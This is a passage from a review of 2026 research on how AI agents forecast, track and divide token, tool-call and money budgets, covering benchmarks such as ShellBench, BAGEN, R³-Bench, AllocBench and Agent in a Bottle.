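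*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives the harness more weight. It compared seven harnesses with three models on programming tasks and found that both success and cost varied substantially between harnesses when the model stayed the same. The small number of models may explain part of the contrast with ShellBench, where the wide gap between the strongest and weakest models makes the effect of the harness look small. Among ShellBench's five best models, the harness accounted for 16.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.4% among the 11 models that ran in every harness.

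Costs in ShellBench varied much more than scores. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $1.94 per attempt in the OpenClaw harness and passed 62.4% of the time. In Pi, a simpler harness, it cost $0.60 and passed 65.3% of the time. Averaged over all the harnesses, Astra cost $1.10 per attempt and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.19, although their pass rates were about one percentage point apart. Each success cost about $1.76 with Astra and $0.31 with Sol.

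Raising reasoning effort had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19 percentage points between its lowest and highest effort settings, but the three best models gained only 3 to 4, and Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4. Albayaydh and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, so the benefit seems to depend on the model and the task.

### Longer tasks and wasted calls

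All these tests use fairly short tasks. The median ShellBench run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness. The average MCP-Atlas run took between 27 seconds and just over three minutes, depending on the model. High scores on such tasks are weak evidence about an agent that works for days.

The review by Albayaydh and colleagues includes older, less encouraging evidence on longer work. In a 2025 study, web agents completed 40% to 50% of tasks in a short version, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks followed a long history of other interactions. The necessary information was still in the context window, but the agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. Another 2025 study found that coding agents in long conversations reread files and repeated calls that had already failed.

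An agent can do each part of a task well and still fail the task as a whole. TravelPlanner tests whether an agent can produce an itinerary that meets many conditions at once. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual conditions far more often. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and combining such models with programs that checked the plans raised this to about 65%. Much of the improvement therefore came from outside tools.

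Pass rates also don't measure how many correct but unnecessary calls an agent makes. The shortest known solution to an MCP-Atlas task takes about ten calls on average and the limit is 100, so an agent could make ten times as many calls as necessary and still pass. Time per task gives a rough idea of how agents differ in efficiency. Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model GLM-5.1 had similar pass rates, 79.1% and 75.6%, but GLM-5.1 took about twice as long per task.

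Agents can also waste their users' money. In a ShellBench task about freight charges, 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Such a payment could cost the user far more than the run itself, even if the agent used very few tokens.

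## Experiments on whether agents know what a task will cost

An agent's efficiency doesn't necessarily show whether it knows how much of a resource it is using. Researchers test this knowledge by asking the agent to predict its use and comparing the prediction with the actual amount. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* with eight models and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each model could look through the code and run commands before predicting how many tokens it would need to fix the problem.

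The forecasts were poor, with a correlation with actual use of at most 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. All eight models tended to guess too low, especially for the tokens they would read, which could number in the millions. Forecasting could also be expensive. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task, but two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task.

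Experts' time estimates did not predict token use much better. Of the problems that experts expected to take a programmer more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average problem expected to take under 15 minutes.

One reason is that the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. Over four attempts, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Accuracy rose slightly from the attempt with the lowest count to the one with the second lowest, then levelled off. In the attempts with high counts, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

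### Asking for a forecast at every turn

A forecast made at the start cannot use what the agent learns along the way. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues therefore ask for a new one at every turn:

1. The agent does the task without a spending limit, while the researchers record each turn, its cost and the final outcome.
2. They show the same model the record up to the end of turn 1, along with the total spent so far, and ask how much more the task will take.
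3. The model answers with a range, such as 800 to 1,100 tokens, or with "impossible".
4. They repeat the question for every later turn except the last, and compare each answer with what the recorded run went on to spend.

Replaying a finished run keeps the forecasts from affecting the result. Forecasts made during the run would use tokens and change the total the agent was trying to predict.

For successful runs, a range scores points only if it contains the amount of the resource the agent actually went on to use, and narrower ranges score higher. If the true figure is 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,100 scores 0.7, because its width is 30% of the true figure. A range of 900 to 950 scores zero because it misses the true figure, and a range of 0 to 2,000 scores zero because it is too wide.

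Lin and colleagues tested five models on four tasks: Sokoban puzzles, the simulated warehouse, questions that require several searches, and software problems from SWE-bench. The models that performed best on the tasks were not always the best at forecasting. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most problems (72%), Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at judging whether it would succeed, and GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true cost most often (44% of the time). The researchers report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and forecasting. They give this figure for the accuracy of the ranges in one place and for the judgement of success in another, but the link is weak either way.

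In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping could save little of the budget.

Even these late warnings have some value. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run when the model first answered "impossible".

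| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers in successful runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 2.2% |

Stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and half fail. Halving the tokens used on the failures would save $25. If the rule also prevents three successes, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about $8. The real saving would be smaller, because an agent that asked itself the question at every turn would use tokens to answer it.

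A simple formula can do part of this forecasting. The warehouse always runs for 12 turns, so multiplying the average spending per turn so far by the number of turns left gives an estimate of the remaining spending. This often worked as well as the models' forecasts for money, but the models were usually better at forecasting storage space, particularly early in the run.

### Telling the agent how much is left

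An agent can hardly pace itself if it doesn't know how much of its budget is left, so an obvious remedy is to show it the remaining amount. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues tried this at Google with agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages.

Raising the limit on tool calls did little by itself to improve accuracy. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with answers that are hard to find online, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% correctly with up to 10 calls to each tool and 12.6% with up to 100. With the higher limit, it made about 14 searches instead of 8. It usually stopped with most of its calls unused because it had settled on an answer or had no other approach to try.

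The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which puts a short note after each tool result listing the calls used and remaining. With the tracker and only 10 calls per tool, the agent answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, about the same as with 100 calls per tool and no tracker. Each question cost 6.8 cents instead of 9.9. When three models each had 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised their accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points on three sets of questions.

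A more elaborate system, BATS, also considers how many calls it has left when it plans searches and checks answers. With BATS, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.6% on BrowseComp. It scored 18.7% when BATS stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, so a good part of the gain came from using the leftover calls for new attempts.

The tracker shows the remaining budget, but it also gives advice. It begins with guidance on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and each later note includes an instruction to make the best use of resources. The improvement could come from the numbers, the advice or simply the extra text. To separate these effects, researchers would need a comparison group that receives a similar note about something else.

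### A placebo test of budget information

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison with coding agents in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. They fixed their plan in August 2026, before collecting the main data, and completed 5,835 runs. In each run, a model received a short faulty program and wrote a corrected version. The harness ran hidden tests on this version and reported only how many it passed. The model could try again for up to ten turns.

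The main test used 136 programs and Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary server. The researchers separately varied whether the harness enforced a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and whether the instructions mentioned the cap. The sentence about the cap gave the total and explained that both input and output counted towards it. The placebo replaced it with a sentence of similar length that described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations".

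Nabi and colleagues ran every program four times in each condition, using the same four seeds (the numbers that start a model's random choices). Each condition therefore had 544 runs on identical work. They call the experiment randomised, but they did not assign programs to conditions at random.

| Cap enforced? | Added sentence | Programs fixed | Tokens per run | Tokens per fixed program |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
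| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Under the cap, agents told their budget fixed 2.8 percentage points fewer programs than agents that read the placebo. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.2 points fewer to 0.7 points more, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small loss, but not with a large benefit. The two groups used almost the same number of tokens per run, 609 and 602. With a tighter cap that allowed about one attempt, agents told their budget again did slightly worse, by 4.2 points.

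Telling agents their budget raised the share of programs they fixed by 4.4 points compared with adding no sentence, but the placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, the researchers would probably have drawn the opposite conclusion, that disclosing the budget helps. Any extra sentence may have this effect, or the mention of an evaluation may have mattered. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because its main test used only one placebo wording.

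Repeating the information did not help either. Agents that saw a countdown on every turn fixed 58.0% of the programs, compared with 58.7% for agents that saw a neutral line instead. Agents also did no better when they were told to plan within the budget or warned that the attempt would end if they exceeded it.

The cap itself lowered the share of fixed programs by 20 points and cut the tokens used per fixed program to about a twelfth. When the instructions stated the cap but the harness did not enforce it, the agents used an average of 9,281 tokens, about six times the stated limit. This was 8% less than with no added sentence, but the runs without an enforced cap did not include a placebo sentence, so the budget information may not be the reason.

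Budget information could still help other agents. The agents in these tests had enough tokens for about two attempts and no choice of tools, so knowing their balance could improve few decisions. A web-search agent with 100 calls has many more decisions to make. The models were also small, and the researchers dropped a planned test of leading models on larger software problems because they had no money for cloud computing. Still, the 7-point placebo effect is larger than any gain from the Budget Tracker with 100 calls, so those gains are hard to attribute to knowing the balance.

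Developers can already show budgets to much stronger models. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a trial feature that shows Claude Fable 5 and several other models a countdown of the tokens left for the whole task. The limit is advisory, so the model has to manage its own token use.

### Finding the cheapest plan when prices change

An agent that knows its balance still has to compare the prices of its options. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simulated travel planning. An agent has to complete a fixed series of steps, such as identifying a preference, searching for hotels and filtering the results. It can use a separate tool for each step or a combined tool that performs several consecutive steps. Every tool has a listed price, and a combined tool may cost slightly more or less than the separate tools it replaces.

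If a combined tool exists for every run of consecutive steps except the whole series, a task with *n* steps has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible plans, which is 15 for five steps and 127 for eight. GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks but in less than 75% of eight-step tasks. Models that listed more of the possible plans generally did better. The agents had all the prices they needed, so these failures come from planning. An ordinary shortest-path program could solve the same problem almost instantly.

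The researchers then banned a tool, changed the traveller's preferences, removed some combined tools or changed the prices partway through some tasks. The agent received a message about a ban or a new preference, but had to notice new prices and missing tools for itself. Price changes reduced performance the most, lowering GPT-5's rate of exactly optimal plans by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence only 35% of the time.

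Banning a tool changed the best plan more than changing prices did, but hurt performance less. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unannounced change is harder because the agent has to detect it before it can replan. A harness could reduce this lack of information by announcing new prices.

The scores probably exaggerate the money lost, because a plan that costs slightly too much counts as a complete failure. Models chose better when the price differences between plans were larger, which suggests that many of their mistakes added little to the price. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may plan better.

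### Training agents to stay within a budget

Most agents learn from rewards for finishing a task, with no penalty for the resources they use. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when agents are penalized during training for going over budget. The study, from Apple and the University of Oxford, used two small Qwen3.5 models and AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps that agents operate by writing code. At every turn, the agent saw its total budget and the amount left, measured in steps, tokens or calls to the apps.

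Agents that could see their remaining budget still often failed to finish within it. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger untrained model completed 37% of tasks within the limit, and the smaller one completed 19%. Under token limits, the larger model stayed within budget in fewer than half of its runs. Ordinary training for task success improved the results, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets.

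The researchers compared several ways to reward an agent that has a budget *B* and spends *C*. The simplest gives 1 point for a success with *C* ≤ *B* and nothing otherwise. A stricter rule gives −1 whenever *C* exceeds *B*, even if the agent completes the task. Other rules reduce the reward gradually as overspending grows. One of these combines two penalties, one that rises when the agent often exceeds a particular budget and one that depends on the size of the overrun.

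The combined rule had the smallest average shortfall, at 2.9 percentage points below the best method for each budget. The simplest rule was nearly as good, at 3.3 points. The strict rule generally produced the fewest overruns, but its average shortfall was 6.0 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest it made agents hesitant near the limit, so the agents gave up on some tasks they could have finished.

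Results also depended on whether the agent could exceed its budget during training. Stopping every practice run at the limit led to a shortfall of 7.6 points, more than twice that of the simplest rule. When a run goes over budget and earns no reward, training can discourage the actions that made it too long. Stopping the run at the limit removes some of those actions from the data.

The trained agents changed how they worked as well as when they stopped. They made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had 10 steps and about 1.5 when they had 32. An agent trained only for success made about one call per step whatever its budget. The improvements also appeared on budgets the agents had not seen in training, on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. No method kept every run within its budget. The researchers also trained a separate agent for each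 kind of resource.

An agent can also learn to keep track of what it has left without being shown. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions with a limited number of searches. Early in training, the model could see how many searches remained, but later it received only the total at the start and had to keep count itself. With a limit of five searches, a trained Qwen2.5-7B answered 43.1% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks. The same model scored 22.7% with BATS and no training, which fits Lamb and colleagues' finding that small models make poor use of being shown what they have left. Much of that gap comes from training in search itself, since a rival training method without adjustable budgets reached 40.3%.

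Searches are easy to count, which helps explain why an agent can do without the balance. Forecasting the resources that unfinished work will need is harder to teach. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether Sokoban runs would succeed and what resources they would still need. Training on worked examples raised its accuracy in predicting success from 25.5% to about 90%. Accuracy can overstate a model's skill when most runs fail. Qwen3 235B, for instance, solved only 7% of its puzzles, so predicting failure for every one of those runs would be correct about 93% of the time.

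Its cost ranges improved less. The share that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after worked examples and further training with rewards. Wider ranges could raise the share above 90%, but they were too vague to help with planning. The trained model did better in the warehouse, where its ranges contained the true cost 78.5% of the time. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

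### What information and training leave unsolved

Missing information explains failures like those in CostBench, where prices changed without notice, but it explains much less of the overspending. Lamb and colleagues' agents saw their balance at every turn and still exceeded it when they had not been trained to stay within a budget. Similar agents with the same information did much better after that training. Most of the overspending therefore comes from training that rewarded success regardless of spending. This explanation also fits the placebo experiment, in which models without budget training ignored a stated limit unless the harness enforced it.

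Training does less to reduce uncertainty about the work itself. Bai and colleagues found a twofold spread in token use among four attempts, which gives a rough idea of the limit. If token use follows a lognormal distribution, as quantities that vary by multiples often do, that spread implies that about one attempt in three uses either more than 1.4 times the typical amount or less than 0.7 times. Even a perfect forecast of typical use would be at least that far off on those attempts, unless the agent could tell in advance which kind of attempt it was about to make. Evidence from the run can narrow the range, but only after the agent has used part of its token budget.

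Late recognition of failure may be easier to fix, because a model can contain signs of trouble that do not appear in its answers. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes simple classifiers that predict from the first round whether a run will fail, using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Stopping runs based on these predictions saved up to 60% of the generated tokens in a text-based crafting game, with a target of keeping 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (2026) uses a separate predictor that needs only a short stretch of the agent's actions and their results, so it also works without access to the model's internals.

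*Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that such predictors may simply recognise hard tasks. If a monitor stops a coding agent after 20,000 tokens because the problem was always too difficult, a filter could have rejected the problem before the agent started. Monitoring the run is justified only if it can distinguish a bad attempt from a good one at the same problem, since a fresh start might then succeed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) separates agents that keep using resources after the evidence shows they need outside help from agents that give up too soon, before trying a reasonable repair such as repeating a request after a temporary fault.

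An agent that plans how to use its budget of model calls spends some of those calls on the planning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which one part of the agent reviews progress, proposes next steps and weighs them against the remaining budget, while other parts do the work. The planning calls count towards the same limit as the rest. On a test of rebuilding software, with 1,200 calls per problem, GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of the checks with this system and 63.7% with a simpler one that chose each action in a single call. The system also changed how the agent stored and retrieved earlier work, so better budgeting may explain only part of the gain. With small budgets, the extra planning could leave too few calls for the task and make the results worse.

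## Experiments on dividing one budget among several tasks

An agent that uses its budget well on one task may still divide a budget badly among several. Most benchmarks cannot detect this because they give each task its own budget, so an agent loses nothing by using all of it. In 2026, researchers tested models that had to divide one budget among exam problems, future tools or millions of similar items.

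### Six problems and one budget

R³-Bench, the test of resource rationality by Wang and colleagues, gives a model a set of six problems from olympiad mathematics, competitive programming or abstract puzzles. Each set contains three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, in random order and without labels. Every correct answer earns one point, whatever the problem's difficulty.

Without tools, the model writes a single response and the budget limits its tokens. With tools, the model works in a command line, and the budget limits the number of commands that compute something, such as running Python or compiling a program. Thinking and saving an answer don't count toward this limit. Some models use far more tokens or commands than others, so the researchers first measured how much each model used on six problems with no budget. They then set each model's budget to either 20% or 80% of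 that amount.

To find out what a better division could achieve, Wang and colleagues built an oracle, a reference score computed with hindsight. They first had each model try each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. They then used the success rates from these runs to solve the knapsack problem described earlier, giving each problem one of the five budget levels or nothing. With six options for each of six problems, a computer can check all 46,656 combinations.

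The oracle scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons, one for each combination of six models, three subjects, two budgets and two settings. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics with a budget of one command, which left almost nothing to divide. The table averages the results over the six models and three subjects.

| Setting | Budget | Problems solved out of six | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
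| Without tools | 20% | 1.72 | 2.93 |
| Without tools | 80% | 2.97 | 4.07 |
| With tools | 20% | 3.09 | 4.14 |
| With tools | 80% | 3.98 | 5.04 |

Models with four times the budget solved about one more problem. If the oracle's result is taken at face value, dividing the small budget as the oracle did would also have let them solve about one more. The larger budget hardly reduced the gap between the models and the oracle, which stayed between 1.0 and 1.2 problems.

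The longer prompt explains little of the gap. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget. The models' success rate was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone.

### Where the budget went

Models tended to work through the problems in the order they appeared. Without tools, every model solved the sixth problem less often than the first at both budget levels, although the order was unrelated to difficulty. With the small budget, models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with 17% in an equal split.

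Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, found the same pattern in seven models that took mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each question showed its point value, and the model had one token budget for the whole exam. Later questions tended to get fewer tokens. The correlation between a question's position and the tokens spent on it was −0.17 in five-question exams and −0.48 in twenty-question exams. The correlation between points and tokens never exceeded 0.11. When the researchers told the models to plan their budget, the models spread their tokens more evenly, but point values still had little effect on how they divided them.

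For R³-Bench, people read the record of every run to find the main reason a model had missed a problem that the oracle would have given part of the budget. With the small budget, the most common reason for four of the six models was that they had spent it on other problems. This explained 42% of such misses for GLM-5.2 and 95% for Hy-3. In one run, a seventh model, DeepSeek-Chat, had ten commands for six programming problems. It used all ten on a single easy problem, fixing one error after another, and scored zero. In its solo runs, it had solved four of the other five problems with two commands each.

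With the large budget, four models failed most often by starting a problem they could solve when it was their only task, then stopping without submitting an answer. This accounted for 38% to 67% of the misses. With the smaller budget, the typical mistake was neglecting problems. Qwen3.7-Max most often reached the problem too late at both budget levels. The exact shares are uncertain because only one person classified each run.

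An agent can also waste its budget by being too cautious. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) had older models compete on sets of 12 programming problems, with one pool of credits to pay for tokens, hints and tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many problems, made more mistakes and won. GPT-5-Codex attempted only those it was confident about and came second. GPT-5-Codex scored as many as 29 points in some runs, while the best models averaged about 15, and the researchers attribute its lower average entirely to strategy. A few high scores are weak evidence for that, since they could also be due to luck.

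### How far hindsight exaggerates the gap

The R³-Bench oracle is told in advance which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each one would take. An agent has to use part of its budget to find this out, so it would score below the oracle even if it made perfect decisions.

The oracle also benefits from luck in the solo runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at each of three budget levels that fit within the total budget. Five attempts per level might produce success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, and the oracle would choose the level with 80%. On average, the best of three such measurements is 68%, although the true chance is 50%. The effect is smaller when one level is clearly best.

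Statisticians call this bias the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it for systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the one with the best score. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) chose ways of dividing a budget and scored them on the same data, which overstated their value by about 7% on one dataset and 24% on another, but not at all on two more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the sampling error, but they also point out that the oracle can choose from only five budget levels and might do better with more finely spaced levels, so the bias does not all run in one direction.

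The paper also compares the models with an equal split of the budget, which doesn't require knowing which problems are solvable. With the large budget and no tools, the equal split beat three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, though the results section lists four. Its score is again calculated from the solo runs, in a way that favors it. A problem counts as solved if any of the 25 solo attempts succeeded using no more than a sixth of the total budget. If each attempt had a 10% chance of doing so, the problem would count as solved 93% of the time. An agent that actually split its budget equally would get only one attempt at each problem, so the result doesn't show that models would improve by following this rule.

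Wang and colleagues got better evidence from new runs in which the harness made the agent use one command on every problem before using a second on any. This rule used no information from the solo runs. The table shows the results for programming with the small budget of seven or eight commands.

| Model | Own choice | One command on each problem first | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.10 | 4.90 |
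| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.00 |

In programming, the rule closed 65% of the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 48% for GLM-5.2 and 28% for Hy-3, so at least that much of the gap came from poor decisions rather than the oracle's hindsight. In mathematics and abstract puzzles, the rule helped in some cases and hurt in others, and Hy-3's score on puzzles fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent can judge from a compiler error or a failed test whether a program deserves more work, but often learns little from a quick look at a puzzle.

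A program outside the model can also divide the budget. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes one that estimates how much each question would benefit from more tokens and gives none to questions unlikely to benefit enough. It was more accurate than an equal split of the same budget, especially when tokens were scarce, but still fell short of an oracle.

R³-Bench is less informative about the strongest agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with their thinking mode off, which reduced their natural token use and therefore their budgets. Under the tightest budget without tools, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract puzzles. No division of 36 tokens could achieve much, because even the oracle solved fewer than two of the six.

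### When to build a reusable tool

An agent can also spend part of its budget on a tool that lets it complete later tasks with fewer resources. For example, an agent that cleans up sales files could correct each file separately or write a script for all files with the same layout. The script saves resources only if that layout comes up often enough, which the agent may not know when it sees the first file.

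*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested this decision with streams of 60 tasks of eight types. The agent may build only three tools, each of which handles one type. Building a tool earns the agent one point for the current task and one for each later task of that type. Three common types each make up 28.3% of the tasks on average, and five rare types make up 3% each. The agent knows that there are eight types but not how often each occurs.

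A common type appears about 17 times in 60 tasks and a rare one about twice, so an agent that uses one of the three tools on a rare type loses about 15 points. An agent that waits until a type appears a second time loses only one point, for the task it lets pass.

Suppose an agent knew these frequencies but not which types were common. There would be a 15% chance that the first task belonged to a rare type, so building a tool immediately would lose an average of 0.15 × 15, or about 2.3 points. Once the type has appeared twice, the chance that it is rare is typically 3% to 6%, and the expected loss falls to between 0.5 and 0.9 points. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss from building by 1.4 to 1.8 points but loses one point in the meantime.

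The penalty for building at first sight is larger than this on the actual streams, because Wang and Xu discarded any stream without a rare type among the first three tasks. That alone raises the chance of a rare first task from 15% to 39%. On the streams they used, an agent that always waits for a second appearance earns 43.0 points on average, and one that builds at first sight earns 34.6. The researchers also simulated ordinary streams, in which any mix of frequencies was equally likely, and there waiting earned 37.0 points and building at first sight earned 36.7. The models could not have detected that their streams were unusual, so building early does not by itself show poor judgement.

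A better test is whether a model behaves consistently. Wang and Xu presented the same 24 streams in four versions. In the simplest, the tasks are coloured balls, and keeping a ball also collects all later balls of that colour. The second uses mathematics problems, which the model can claim without solving. The third requires code with each claim, but the code doesn't have to work. In the fourth, the model writes real scripts and runs them on later problems. The table shows how often the models used one of their three choices the first time they saw a type.

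| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Code required | Working scripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited in the ball game and almost never waited when they wrote working scripts. Three of them changed as soon as they had to write code, even though the code's quality did not affect the score. The streams were identical in every version, so their design cannot explain the change. However, both GPT models ran without reasoning, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote no script in 13 of the 24 streams, so its 88% covers only the scripts it wrote.

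The change in behaviour was larger than the loss of points. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 37.5 points in the ball game and 32.7 when it had to supply code, compared with 49.7 for the best choice in hindsight. In another experiment, each commitment reduced the score by 24 points, so much that building almost nothing was best, and doing nothing would have scored zero. When Haiku had to supply code, it still used all three commitments and averaged −38.5 points. In the ball game it waited longer before committing, but it still finished with −33.4.

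Wang and Xu then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the ball game. Its rate of committing at first sight fell from 74% to 6%, and the new habit carried over to versions with coins, arrows and potions. It did not carry over to mathematics problems, even when the model was given working scripts and had no code to write. In that case, the rate was 91% before training and 95% after. The experiment tested one training method on one small model, and training with real tool-building tasks might work better.

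The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that ordinary training on code causes the eagerness. Coding datasets usually consist of unrelated problems, so a tool written for one problem doesn't help with the next. They suggest having one agent decide when a tool is worth building and another write it, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 never committed at first sight when they could claim a problem without code.

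In more realistic work, agents reuse only some of what they build. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol created 776 program files while doing computer tasks and ran 25% of them more than once. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that on one set of office tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 reused 12 of its 21 tools in later tasks and GPT-5.5 reused 6 of its 12. On another set, GPT-5.5 reused every tool it made. Tasks in which agents used their own tools showed no detectable gain in average score. Low reuse doesn't prove waste, because a script that runs once can replace dozens of separate steps.

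When making a tool uses tokens rather than one of a limited number of slots, deciding whether to make it resembles the classic problem of whether to rent or buy. Suppose a script takes 10,000 tokens to write and saves 2,000 tokens each time it runs. An agent that does the job by hand five times and then writes the script uses 10,000 extra tokens on the manual work and 10,000 on the script. This total is at most twice the minimum possible with hindsight, however often the job comes up. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to agents that turn repeated computer work into a program, and also sets aside tokens in case the program fails.

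### Millions of items and one budget

An agent that receives all the work at once faces no uncertainty about reuse. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2.6 and 5.6 million items of one kind to process. One task was to extract details such as the material from product listings, another was to judge whether products matched a shopper's search, and a third was to detect text written by AI. The agent had ten hours, a powerful graphics chip and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached tokens counting as a tenth.

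That budget allows only about one or two tokens per item, so the model cannot read everything itself. It has to build something that uses fewer tokens, such as a set of rules or a small model trained on a few thousand examples it has labelled. The more tokens it uses to label examples, the fewer it has left to test and correct the result. The researchers compared the final answers with those the same model gave when shown a sample of 1,000 items one at a time.

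In one of the best results, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.461 out of 1 on the product listings for about $31. Reading every listing individually would have scored about 0.483 and cost an estimated $27,914. But a model that was good at the task did not always produce a good low-cost solution. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 on individual listings, while their low-cost solutions scored 0.405 and 0.154.

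Ten models made two attempts at each of the three tasks, for 60 runs in total. In 48 of them, the score was below the 95% confidence interval for what the same model achieved one item at a time. Matching that score may not be possible within the budget, so Sonthalia and colleagues also compared the agents with a fixed script that had the same number of tokens. The script used GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheap model, to label randomly chosen items until the tokens ran out, then trained two small models on the labels. The better of the two small models beat the agent in 31 of the 60 runs, and both beat it in 21.

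The harness stopped 21 runs because they had used all their tokens. In eight of these, four of them by GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent had not delivered the required answer file. The agents could check their balance at any time, and their instructions warned that the run would end when the budget ran out. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of examples using model calls that counted against its budget, and the tokens ran out soon afterwards. Saving a rough set of answers early would have protected it from a score of zero.

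Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 of these runs without stopping them at the limit. With the new results, 47 of the 60 runs still fell clearly short of the one-at-a-time score, only one fewer than before. But some gains were large: Claude Opus 5's average on detecting AI text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, higher than its score on individual documents, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average on product listings rose from 0.184 to 0.386. Part of these gains may be luck, since the researchers repeated only runs that had ended badly, and a second attempt would often go better anyway.

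The other 39 runs ended because the agent declared the job finished, and many of their weak results were not caused by a shortage of tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 twice ran a small ready-made model over all the product listings without training it for the task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once opened a file of 2.6 million items, saw the first 49 lines and ignored a message that there were more. It submitted 49 answers with almost 99% of its tokens unused.

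## Open-ended research with money, computers and a deadline

Most of the tests described so far have a clear definition of success, such as a correct answer or a working program. Researchers often have no such definition, and they have to decide which idea deserves a week of computing, when an approach has failed and whether the result is good enough to publish. An agent doing this work has to manage tokens, computer time and a deadline together, and it can fail by stopping too soon as well as by running out of tokens or time.

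### An earlier test: one success in fifteen runs

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) tested agents on five research papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. The researchers removed each paper's new method from its code, kept the data, older methods and scoring scripts, and asked the agent to invent a better method. The agent had one GPU (the type of chip that trains AI models), 12 to 24 hours and $10 to $20 for model calls.

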